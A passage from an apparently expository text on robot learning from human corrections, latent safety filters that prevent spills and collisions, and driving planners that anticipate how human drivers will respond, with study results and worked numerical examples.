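To work in real time, the arm keeps only its best estimate of the weights, rather than a probability for every possible set. In a simulation small enough to run both methods, regret on a normalised scale was only slightly higher with the single estimate (0.62) than with the full set of probabilities (0.55).

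An arm could also adopt the bent path as its new plan without updating its weights. Bajcsy simulated this with an arm that carried coffee over a laptop. Each push changed only the nearby stretch of the path, so the simulated person had to keep pushing. The arm that updated its weights avoided the laptop unaided after four corrections. Learned weights also carry over to new situations, so if someone pushes the arm lower over one table, it will stay lower over the next.

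Ten people then tried a real seven-jointed arm, both with learning and with impedance control alone. The arm carried a cup and made one mistake per task: it tilted the cup, held it too high or took it over a laptop. Participants saw the right path beforehand and had to correct the arm with as little pushing as possible. With the learning arm they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path came closer to the right one (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated both arms from 1 to 7, and higher ratings are better:

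| Rating | Yields only | Yields and learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Learning did not make the arm more predictable. One participant felt that a hard enough push sometimes switched it into another mode. All ten participants had technical backgrounds. In each task the arm could change only one weight, so a clumsy push could not teach it anything about a second feature.

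### When one push changes two features

It is hard to move an arm with seven joints in one respect only. Suppose a woman wants her mug carried lower. She presses down on the arm, and her hand also twists it a little. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and α set to 1, the update looks like this:

| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Feature on the planned path | 0.8 | 0.1 |
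| Feature on the bent path | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Change | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| New weight if the arm updates everything | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| New weight if it updates only the largest change | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the arm updates all its weights, it gets the height right but also lowers its estimate of how much she minds tilting, which is unintended learning. The next time a tilted grip makes the path a little shorter, the arm is more likely to use it. To restore the old weight, she has to push the mug upright, and that push may lift the arm again.

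Bajcsy's remedy is to update only one feature's weight after each push. The method assumes that each push is meant to correct a single feature, and it picks the feature that changed most. The person can still correct several features during a task with separate pushes. The features must share a common scale, because otherwise the method would compare changes in centimetres with changes in degrees.

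In simulation, Bajcsy tested this with a clumsy teacher who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The teacher had to intervene in 5.24 time steps on average when the arm updated all features at once, and in 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a teacher who pushed perfectly, the two methods gave identical results.

Twelve people then compared the methods on the real arm. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both the height and the cup's angle were. When both were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones than updating everything did (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, it led to a better cup angle but a worse height. This may be because some pushes changed the angle more than the height, which would have made the arm update the angle when the person wanted to correct the height.

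In both tasks, fewer updates went in the wrong direction, and participants noticed that they had less to undo. But they did not push more gently or for less time, and the paths the arm followed were no better overall. The method mainly preserves the parts of the objective that the robot already has right. The study used three easy-to-understand features, and a household robot would need many more.

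### Corrections about something the robot does not know

Both methods assume that the person is correcting a feature the robot represents. Suppose the arm represents only height, and a man pushes it because it is too close to his face. Almost any push changes the height a little, so the arm learns something false about height. Keeping a probability for every possible weight does not help, because no weight on height can capture distance from his face. Similarly, a robot that considers only two doors as destinations cannot infer that somebody is walking to a coffee machine.

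In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot check whether any of its hypotheses explains the push. They use the confidence parameter β, which a drone can also use to detect when a pedestrian is not behaving as predicted. β is high if the push makes sense under some set of weights and low if it looks like noise under all of them.

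For a push, they estimate β from wasted effort. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. The real system works with torques at the joints, but this example uses forces in three directions, so k is 3. Let λ be 0.1, and suppose the arm knows only about height. The man pushes with 3 newtons downwards and 4 newtons sideways, for a total of 5 newtons. A push of 3 newtons straight down would have changed the height just as much. The squares of the two forces differ by 25 − 9 = 16, so β is about 0.9. If he had pushed 3 newtons down and only half a newton sideways, the difference would have been 0.25 and β would have been 60.

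To decide what counts as low, the researchers collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes concerned a known feature. From these the robot learns which values of β are typical of each case. For a new push it can then calculate the probability p that the push concerns something it knows, taking into account the size of the feature change as well as β. The update becomes

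new weight = old weight − α × p × (change in the feature)

With p at 100 per cent, this is the ordinary rule. With p at 10 per cent, a push that would have raised the weight on height from 0.2 to 0.6 raises it only to 0.24.

In one demonstration, the arm's objective included only its distance from the table, while the person was trying to keep the mug upright. The arm learned a false weight and its path began to oscillate when β was fixed, but its weights hardly changed when β was estimated.

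Bobu's team then ran a study with 12 people and a two-by-two design. The arm either kept β fixed or estimated it, and participants corrected either something the arm had a feature for or something it did not. The researchers measured regret, which is how far the arm's behaviour fell short of the ideal. When the arm had no feature for the correction, estimating β reduced regret (p = 0.001). When it had one, regret did not differ between the methods, so the extra caution did not hinder ordinary learning. An arm with a low β avoids learning a false lesson about height, but it still hasn't learned what the man wanted and is still too close to his face.

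### Mistaking one reason for another

The same idea works for demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole task. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide it from a shelf to a table while it held a cup. The arm had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right objective. The arm had no feature for distance from the participant's body, and when participants tried to keep the cup away from themselves, the confidence β was low for every candidate objective.

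The method made a mistake when the researchers repeated the second task from a different starting position. Some participants kept the cup away from their bodies by a route that also kept it away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the arm inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Such an arm might behave safely until someone moved the laptop, and then swing the coffee past its user. When the arm learned from all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low because other participants had taken routes that did not fit the goal of protecting the laptop.

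Giving the robot more features doesn't reliably solve this. In the example with the man's face, a robot whose only feature was height treated 4 newtons of sideways effort as wasted. If it also had a feature for a laptop on the man's side of the arm, that feature would explain the sideways effort, and β would be high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that misspecification becomes harder to detect as the set of hypotheses grows more expressive, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single input. The robot then needs many varied inputs to detect that no hypothesis explains them all. A robot whose objective is a large neural network may therefore be wrong about what its user wants and show no sign of it.

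### Teaching a missing feature

When β is low and the person is working together with the robot, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification. It can ask the person to teach it a new feature, which Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a method from 2021, does with feature traces. To teach "distance from the laptop", a person places the arm right over the laptop, where the problem is worst, and moves it to where there is no problem. A neural network learns a value that falls steadily along each trace and is similar across all the starting points and across all the end points. A few traces teach the network more about the feature than a few complete demonstrations would, because each trace shows only that feature.

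Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a trace can still be ambiguous. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. They propose that the person move the object instead of correcting the robot's motion. The robot replays the same path while the person shifts the laptop in a virtual scene until the path is acceptable. Because nothing else has moved, the edit must be about the laptop. The virtual scene also lets people swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter.

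They tested the idea with the older method and with new models that take the objects' positions and properties as input. When a cup stood next to the laptop, none of the models could identify from the robot's movements which object mattered. With edits to the scene, a model that used hand-designed measurements of each object's position relative to the gripper learned something close to the right feature. Models that had to learn these relationships marked too wide an area as forbidden. These models did better when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, and they correctly learned to ignore the laptop when the cup was closed.

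The older method failed with scene edits partly because its inputs contained too little information about the objects. Ngui and colleagues also produced all the traces themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would find it natural to move the laptop, or would make tidy edits if they did. Once the robot has the feature, it still needs a weight for it. They suggest learning the weight from edits that make a path only just acceptable, but leave this to future work.

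### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the person hasn't shown it how much the feature matters. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at a distance of 10 centimetres in one demonstration, 35 in the next and 60 in the third. Either they don't care about the laptop or they were too busy to attend to it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows why a robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether a feature doesn't matter to a person or the person didn't attend to it. Its model gives each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attended to that feature. The probability of a demonstration depends only on each feature's β multiplied by its weight. The model therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour when a laptop matters a great deal but got no attention (weight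 2, β of 0) as when the person is attentive but the laptop doesn't matter (weight 0, β of 2), because both products are 0.

Their robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and asks about them. Normal variation differs between features, so the robot compares the variation in each feature with that of simulated teachers who either did or did not attend to the feature. A large language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. This saves the user from pointless questions, but it could stop the robot from asking about an unusual preference. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and requests more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives the named feature a high β and the others a low one.

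Twelve people tested the questions on a real arm. In one condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without saying why. In another, it first showed the path it would currently take. In the third, it named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. The table shows the average change in how good the robot's chosen paths were, on a normalised scale:

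| What the robot did before asking | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was clearly better (p < 0.001), although the gain was small. Much of the gain came from how the robot used the answers. When the researchers treated every demonstration in that condition as equally informative about all features, the score fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But justifying that weighting requires knowing what the person was attending to, which the robot learns by asking a specific question. People who only watched the robot's path often misidentified its problem.

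Participants rated their workload at 25.6 on average with the targeted questions, compared with 28.1 and 28.3 in the other conditions, but the differences were not significant. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred to see the path, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when it asks about the wrong one. Merker and colleagues tested that part of the method only in simulation, where it generally recovered the right objective with fewer extra demonstrations than random questions did.

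### What the timing of a correction reveals

A person who corrects a robot also chooses when to step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, examined whether the timing helps a robot work out what the person wants. In their study, 120 people each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it put blocks into coloured holes, sometimes aiming slightly off target or at the wrong colour. Participants made 3,585 corrections. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following paths fixed in advance.

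The researchers trained a neural network to predict when someone with a given goal would intervene. They then used Bayesian updating to infer a person's goal from the timing of the intervention, much as a robot infers from a woman's steps which door she wants.

At the start of a correction, the robot can sense where the person has grabbed it and which way they are pulling. Adding the correction's timing improved the robot's estimate of the goal when the researchers left out corrections in the last tenth of the arm's path, but made it worse when they included them. Once the person had let go, timing did not improve the estimate, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole. So timing may let a robot start helping sooner, but in this simple task it did not help the robot learn a more exact objective.

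The network also predicted interventions better when it used several aspects of the arm's motion, including its direction and smoothness, than when it used only the path's efficiency. People seem to step in partly because a movement looks wrong, even if it would have ended well. This poses a difficulty for methods that learn from corrections using a noisily rational model based on efficiency alone.

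Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same data to learn how people judge a robot's behaviour from moment to moment. The first version assumed that the person's opinion of the robot fell steadily until they intervened. The second assumed that they preferred each moment of the corrected movement to the corresponding moment of the movement it replaced. The first version was better at predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for the second. The second was better at inferring the goal. A combination did well at both, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used these judgements to control a robot, so it is unknown whether they would lead to fewer corrections.

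### Which corrections to ignore

All these methods assume that the person is trying to help and roughly knows how. But people make mistakes, and the way a robot behaves can cause some of them. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues found that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot appears more competent. A robot that learned from the needless corrections could get worse at something it had been doing well.

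The way a robot asks for feedback also affects how informative the answers are. In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and rated whether it kept enough distance from others. One group gave a thumbs up or down whenever they liked. The other had to answer after every third crate that the robot took to a conveyor belt. The prompted group gave more ratings (about nine each, compared with five), and more of them were positive (93 per cent, compared with 78). But the unprompted ratings were a much closer match to how safe people later said they had felt.

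The prompts appeared just after the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. Even so, a robot that treats a routine thumbs up as proof that nothing is wrong may be learning from politeness. Silence is no better evidence, since the researchers had to exclude four other participants who never gave feedback. Merker's targeted questions avoid part of this problem because they concern a specific gap in the robot's knowledge.

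β is a poor guide to a teacher's honesty. It measures whether the robot can explain an input, and a malicious person can be very easy to explain. Somebody who wants the robot to spill coffee can tilt the mug with a clean, efficient twist, and β will be high. A sincere user who pushes the arm away from their face gets a low β if the robot has no feature for faces. A robot that ignores every input with a low β will therefore dismiss some of the people who most need it to listen, while learning readily from a competent saboteur. Bajcsy wants robots to recognise people who are trying to mislead them, but in these experiments the participants were trying to help, so the results say little about how to do it.

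Ignoring a sincere correction makes more work for the person. In the first study with the real arm, the arm that yielded without learning was in effect ignoring everybody. People had to keep pushing it, and they gave it 1.70 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted. Whether a robot should learn from a doubtful push depends on whether ignoring a sincere push would be worse than learning a false lesson. Suppose the person has to push once more if the robot ignores a sincere push, and three times to undo a false lesson. Learning is then worthwhile only if the robot is at least 75 per cent sure that it has understood. If ignoring the push could scald somebody, and we count that as being as bad as 30 extra pushes, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent.

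A false lesson can be dangerous too, especially if it makes the robot less careful. A designer could let a single push raise the weight on tilt but require confirmation before the weight falls below some minimum. With a minimum of 0.4, the woman's clumsy push in the earlier example would have lowered the weight from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of 0.3. Putting spills into the failure set would be a stronger safeguard, because the robot could then no longer trade them against a shorter path.

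The robot can also yield to a push without learning from it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could ignore corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task, but its spring-like controller would still let the person move it out of the way. This protects someone whose correction the robot has misunderstood, at least while they are holding the arm. To guard against sabotage, the designer could have the robot accept lasting changes only from people the owner has authorised. This would prevent a stranger from retraining the robot, but not a malicious authorised user.

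## Preventing spills, breakage and other harms that are hard to specify

To include spills in the failure set, a designer must first define a spill in a form that the robot can compute. There is no simple formula for this like the distance-based one for collisions. Whether sweets fall out of an open bag depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets lie inside it and how fast the arm is moving, and a camera shows little of this. Even with perfect measurements, the designer would need equations for how a gripper, a soft bag and dozens of sweets push against one another. Yet anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

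To prevent a spill, the robot must act before the spill is visible in a photograph. If the arm yanks up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall out even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag. The bag still looks full at that moment, but it is already in the unsafe set, like the braking robot that can no longer stop in time.

In Nakamura and colleagues' 2025 paper on latent safety filters, a robot learns from camera images what failures look like and which actions lead to them.

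### How a latent safety filter works

The first step is to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after a given action. Its encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a list of numbers called the latent state. Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. For the bag of sweets, the researchers trained the model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag cleanly and 150 in which sweets spilled.

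Next, a person labels the recorded images as safe or unsafe. They mark only visible failures, such as sweets on the table, and do not have to work out which earlier movement caused them.

The third step is to train a classifier that gives each latent state a score ℓ, which should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Safe images should score at least a margin δ and failures at most −δ, and training penalises each score by the amount it misses this target. If δ is 0.5, a safe image with a score of 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.3, and a spill with the same score gets 0.7. The latent states with negative scores form the failure set, so ℓ is used in the same way as distance in collision avoidance.

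The fourth step computes the unsafe set by solving the usual equation for the safety value V, with ℓ as the margin and the latent state z in place of distance and speed. The world model predicts the next z. In the simplest experiment z has 544 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid, so the method approximates V by reinforcement learning. A program starts from a recorded image, tries out actions inside the world model, and learns which ones keep V highest. This training requires no further real spills and no demonstrations of how to rescue a badly held bag.

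The filter then supervises the robot in the usual way. Fifteen times a second, it predicts the latent state that the intended action would produce and checks V there. On the real arm, it took over when V fell to 0.3 instead of 0, to allow for errors.

### A car, a stack of blocks and a bag of sweets

The simplest test was a simulated car steering round an obstacle at constant speed. The exact unsafe set is known for this task, so the researchers could check the learned filter against it. The filter used images and the car's heading and had an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a learned filter given the car's exact position. F1 combines the share of states labelled safe that really are safe with the share of safe states that the filter recognises, and a perfect score is 1. Most states in this test were safe, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the error rates were also low.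 The image-based filter labelled about 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states as safe and about 2.7 per cent of the safe states as unsafe. In 250 runs starting from states where a collision was still avoidable, it avoided one 240 times, compared with 246 for the filter given the exact position.

In the second experiment, also simulated, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Its controller had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks but still toppled them in 36 per cent of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20 per cent and raised successful lifts from 64 to 80 per cent. In one recorded sequence, V was negative by step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

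The researchers also tried a rival filter that estimates the probability of a future failure and rejects an action if that probability exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 10 per cent, blocks fell in 28 per cent of runs. With a limit of 5 per cent, they fell in 22 per cent, but the arm left 70 per cent of its tasks unfinished.

The third experiment used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. With a controller that had learned by imitating people, the arm dropped at least one sweet in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6 per cent. The controller was deliberately poor. The people it imitated had lifted the bag by the closed end while the opening was sealed, so it had learned a grasp that spills from an open bag. Without the filter, it often lost about 85 per cent of the contents, while three of the four failures with the filter involved a single sweet.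 Fifteen runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. A well-trained controller dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere.

### A guarantee about the model's world

If V were exact, the filter would guarantee that the robot does its best to avoid failure in the world as its model represents it. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the working system, because the errors in the world model, the classifier and V can add up.

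The researchers tested the bag filter in conditions missing from its recordings. It still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. They suspect that the encoder recognised these as similar bags, but that the world model predicted the movement of a softer one.

Gaps in the recordings can make a filter too restrictive or too permissive. When the simulated car's recordings contained no right turns, its filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the opposite error. In that paper, the car's recordings never showed it entering a certain forbidden region. For that region, the world model predicted that the car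 would jump to a safe place, which made driving into the region look harmless.

A world model needs examples of failure. Recording 150 spills of sweets is easy, but nobody would let a robot scald people 150 times to collect such examples.

### Dangerous scenes that look safe

More recordings do not help if the sensors cannot detect the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The two look identical from outside, but only the full one spills when tilted. With only a camera, the world model put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the arm's finger as well, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

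A designer can compensate by making the filter intervene at a much lower predicted risk, but the filter then also blocks more harmless movements. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose thresholds for the camera-only filter and the filter with touch, aiming to miss about 12 per cent of spills. With either filter, the robot then spilled from the full bottle in 14 per cent of runs. But the camera-only filter allowed only 18 per cent of the harmless movements with the empty bottle, compared with 60 per cent for the filter with touch.

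In another task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The camera-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one with a thermal camera always lifted it. The researchers then trained another world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, and gave its filter only the ordinary camera. This filter had learned that lifting the pan helps but could not measure the heat, and it lifted the pan every time, though often too early and at more variable temperatures.

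Sometimes the image shows a danger, but the encoder discards that information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how cautious this forces a filter to be. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains 40 safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 41 to block the dangerous one. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. It is also the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while blocking every dangerous action in the data. A trained filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions.

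They compared three designs in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid walls and a movable block. They set each filter to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions:

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
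| Separate encoder trained only on the labels | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

The ball also reached 72 per cent of its goals with no filter, but 48 per cent of those runs ended in a collision, compared with 7 per cent with the separate encoder. To find out why the first design did badly, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The first filter distinguished none of the pairs, while the one with the separate encoder distinguished 86 per cent. The first filter met its overall target of 2 per cent but accepted 15 per cent of the dangers caused by the block. The comparison covers one maze and one world model.

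### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo and colleagues' remedy for gaps in the recordings, called UNISafe, adds unfamiliar situations to the failure set. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on situations like those in the recordings and disagree elsewhere. With u for the disagreement and ε for the most that the designer accepts, the new margin is

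min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. If ε is 0.5 and u is 0.8, the second term is negative, so the state counts as a failure even if the classifier finds nothing wrong. The filter then plans ahead to avoid such states, just as it does with spills.

In one simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

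| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe, trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but it overrode the controller about five times as often as the original filter did. The third row is relevant to harms that nobody can safely record, because that version treated every failure as merely unfamiliar. It worked about as well as the original filter, which had learned from real failures, but much less well than using both sources of evidence. On a real arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also reduced the number of collapsed towers.

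Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car enters a slippery zone and travels 1.5 times as fast as its model predicts. The networks' disagreement stays low, and the car crashes when using UNISafe. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next camera image, much as a drone can lower its confidence parameter β after a pedestrian moves unexpectedly. They then use the lowest V within radius q of the predicted latent state.

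The filter adjusts the radius q based on recent errors. In the experiments, the target is for 80 per cent of errors to fall within q. If the latest error falls outside, the next radius must cover 84 per cent of the recorded errors, and if it falls inside, 79 per cent. A fixed upper limit on q keeps the filter from including latent states that correspond to nothing real.

Cao and Bansal compared four filters on recorded successes and failures in 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten frames (about two thirds of a second) late, the best rival filter rescued 50 per cent fewer of the throws that would otherwise have missed. In a separate simulated task with altered timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled because UNISafe treated so many states as unfamiliar. Like the methods that estimate β, Cao and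 Bansal's filter becomes cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong.

### Planning for plausible bad luck

Even a good world model cannot narrow its prediction to one outcome when something relevant is hidden, such as how much oil is on a spatula. The original filter averages over the predicted outcomes, so a likely success can outweigh a serious failure. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, return to the game against an opponent. In their method, LUCID, the opponent chooses the worst plausible next latent state. A state is plausible if it is close to the world model's prediction and resembles states in the recordings. Conformal prediction sets both limits using recordings kept out of training.

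In a simulated task, an arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied. A controller trained by reinforcement learning failed in 54 per cent of runs, with or without the original type of filter. LUCID reduced failures to 19 per cent and raised successes from 44 to 73 per cent. Without the second condition, the requirement to resemble the recordings, the opponent generated physically impossible falls and the arm never completed the task.

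When a real robot arm slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, LUCID cut failures from 44 to 13 per cent. Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by putting different tapes on the spatula. They also used LUCID without a filter, to choose among eight possible movements by generating a bad but plausible outcome for each. This raised the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent. The opponent can choose only outcomes that the world model can represent, so LUCID doesn't protect against kinds of accident missing from its training.

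### Limits given as pictures or words

All these filters have a failure set fixed during training, but a user might want crumbs kept out of one corner of a table today and swept into it tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot an image of the outcome to avoid. A network measures how similar the current situation is to that image, and this measure replaces the classifier's score. The filter is trained with images drawn at random from its recordings as the outcomes to avoid, so it doesn't have to be retrained for each new one.

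Across 50 such images in the simulated car task, the filter's F1 score was 0.971, compared with 0.980 for a filter trained for a single obstacle. But the more flexible filter passed about 8 per cent of unsafe states as safe, twice as many as the single-obstacle filter. On a real arm sweeping chocolates, the filter also worked for a region between those the researchers had trained separate filters for. The filter works only for images like those in its training data.

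A photograph of a mug above a laptop, used to show a robot what to avoid, could mean "keep mugs away from laptops" or "keep everything away from this spot". Agrawal and colleagues trained the similarity measure on the positions of objects, so their robot always follows the second rule.

The instruction "don't carry liquid over electronics" is clearer, and it covers laptops the robot has never encountered. The robot still has to turn it into a failure set. Nakamura and colleagues note that earlier methods could translate instructions into logical rules, but only with known positions and hand-designed conditions, such as one object being above another. They suggest that a large model trained on images and text could label the recordings instead of a person. The rule would then determine the labels, and the remaining steps could stay the same.

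A language model's common sense could supply the rule, as when GPT-4 recognised from a description that a metal bowl in a microwave is dangerous. But the robot must also detect the hazard in its surroundings, and a camera may not show whether the mug is full, just as it did not show the rice in the bottle. If the labelling model mistakes a closed flask for an open cup, the classifier will learn that error and the filter will enforce it.

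Rules like this also differ from "don't spill" because holding a mug above a laptop does no harm by itself. People forbid it because a small slip could ruin the laptop, so the rule is a rough, hand-specified version of the unsafe set. If a designer adds the forbidden states to the failure set, the filter will act even earlier, before the mug gets near the laptop. This adds protection when the world model predicts slips badly, but it also blocks many harmless movements.

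### Who decides what counts as a failure

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a failure. Dropping one sweet was a failure, but spilling rice was a failure only if more than five grains fell. For wax, the threshold was 72 degrees Celsius. Such choices affect the results. If losing up to 5 per cent of the sweets had been acceptable, the filtered arm would have failed in one of 15 runs instead of four.

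AnySafe lets the user pick the image of what to avoid, but whoever labels the calibration data decides how close the robot may come to it. When Agrawal and colleagues labelled positions within 0.3 metres of each other as similar, the simulated car's closest approach to the forbidden place averaged 0.38 metres. When they used 0.5 metres, it averaged 0.57 metres. A user who chose only the image would not know that someone else had set this distance.

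Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish needs from values, and a sweet spilled on the table violates only a preference under that distinction. But a safety filter treats the preference as an absolute constraint, so it will slow the robot down to keep a single sweet from spilling, even when the user is in a hurry. For such harms, a weight in the robot's objective may suit people better, because they can correct the weight.

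A robot with several limits can't always satisfy all of them. Suppose it is carrying a full cup of coffee when someone steps in front of it. Braking hard will spill the coffee, and braking gently will bring the robot 0.1 metres inside the permitted distance from the person. If the designer combines the two limits by taking the smaller margin, the filter compares a spill score of, say, −0.5 for braking hard with a collision margin of −0.1 metres for braking gently. It will brake gently, because −0.1 is the larger number. The designer has to rank the failures explicitly, because the classifier's spill score has no unit and the filter's choice otherwise depends on how someone happened to scale it.

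## Influencing a person during one interaction

Someone who steps in front of a robot will usually react to it, perhaps by stepping back. Many of the prediction methods described so far ignore such reactions or treat them as errors. A robot can instead account for these reactions when planning, and choose its movements partly to cause them. A driverless car does this when it edges towards the next lane to make the driver there slow down.

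### Planning around another driver's response

Driverless cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this approach makes a car defensive and hard for others to read. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the examples of cars that get stuck at a four-way stop or never merge onto a highway. In dense traffic, a gap may open only after a car starts to move over.

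In the 2016 planner, the prediction of what the driver will do depends on what the robot plans to do. The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

response(plan) = the driver's action with the highest R_H, given the plan

chosen plan = the plan with the highest R_R, given response(plan)

R_H scores the outcome by the driver's objective, and R_R by the robot's. For each plan, the robot works out what the driver would do to maximize R_H if they knew the plan. It then picks the plan with the highest R_R given that response.

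Suppose the robot can merge in front of another car or behind it, and the driver of that car can brake gently or keep going:

| Robot's plan | Driver's action | R_H | R_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge in front | Brake | −1 | 5 |
| Merge in front | Keep going | −100 | −100 |
| Merge behind | Brake | −1 | 1 |
| Merge behind | Keep going | 0 | 2 |

If the robot merges in front, the driver's best response is to brake, and the robot scores 5. If it merges behind, the driver keeps going and the robot scores 2. A planner that accounts for the driver's response therefore merges in front. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts that they will keep going either way, so it assigns merging in front a score of −100 and merges behind. Sadigh and colleagues show the same contrast between the two kinds of planner in a lane change.

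The robot needs to know R_H, the human driver's reward function. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as a weighted sum of features, such as the distances to other cars and to the edges of the road. Researchers estimate the weights from recordings of people in a driving simulator. On the road, the car carries out only the first action of its plan, observes how the driver reacts, and plans again.

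Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The robot leads by choosing a plan, and the driver follows by taking that plan as fixed. In a fuller model, both parties would try to influence each other, but Dragan explains that this model would take too much computation and often have several solutions, with no way to tell which one the person had in mind. The fuller model also describes everyday human decisions poorly. A weakness of the simpler game, as *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out, is that the modelled driver has access to the robot's plan, whereas a real driver sees only what the car has done so far.

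The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes so that they would move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. To make the car slow a driver down, the researchers included minus the square of the driver's speed in the score R_R. If the driver slowed from 20 to 15 metres per second, that term rose from −400 to −225.

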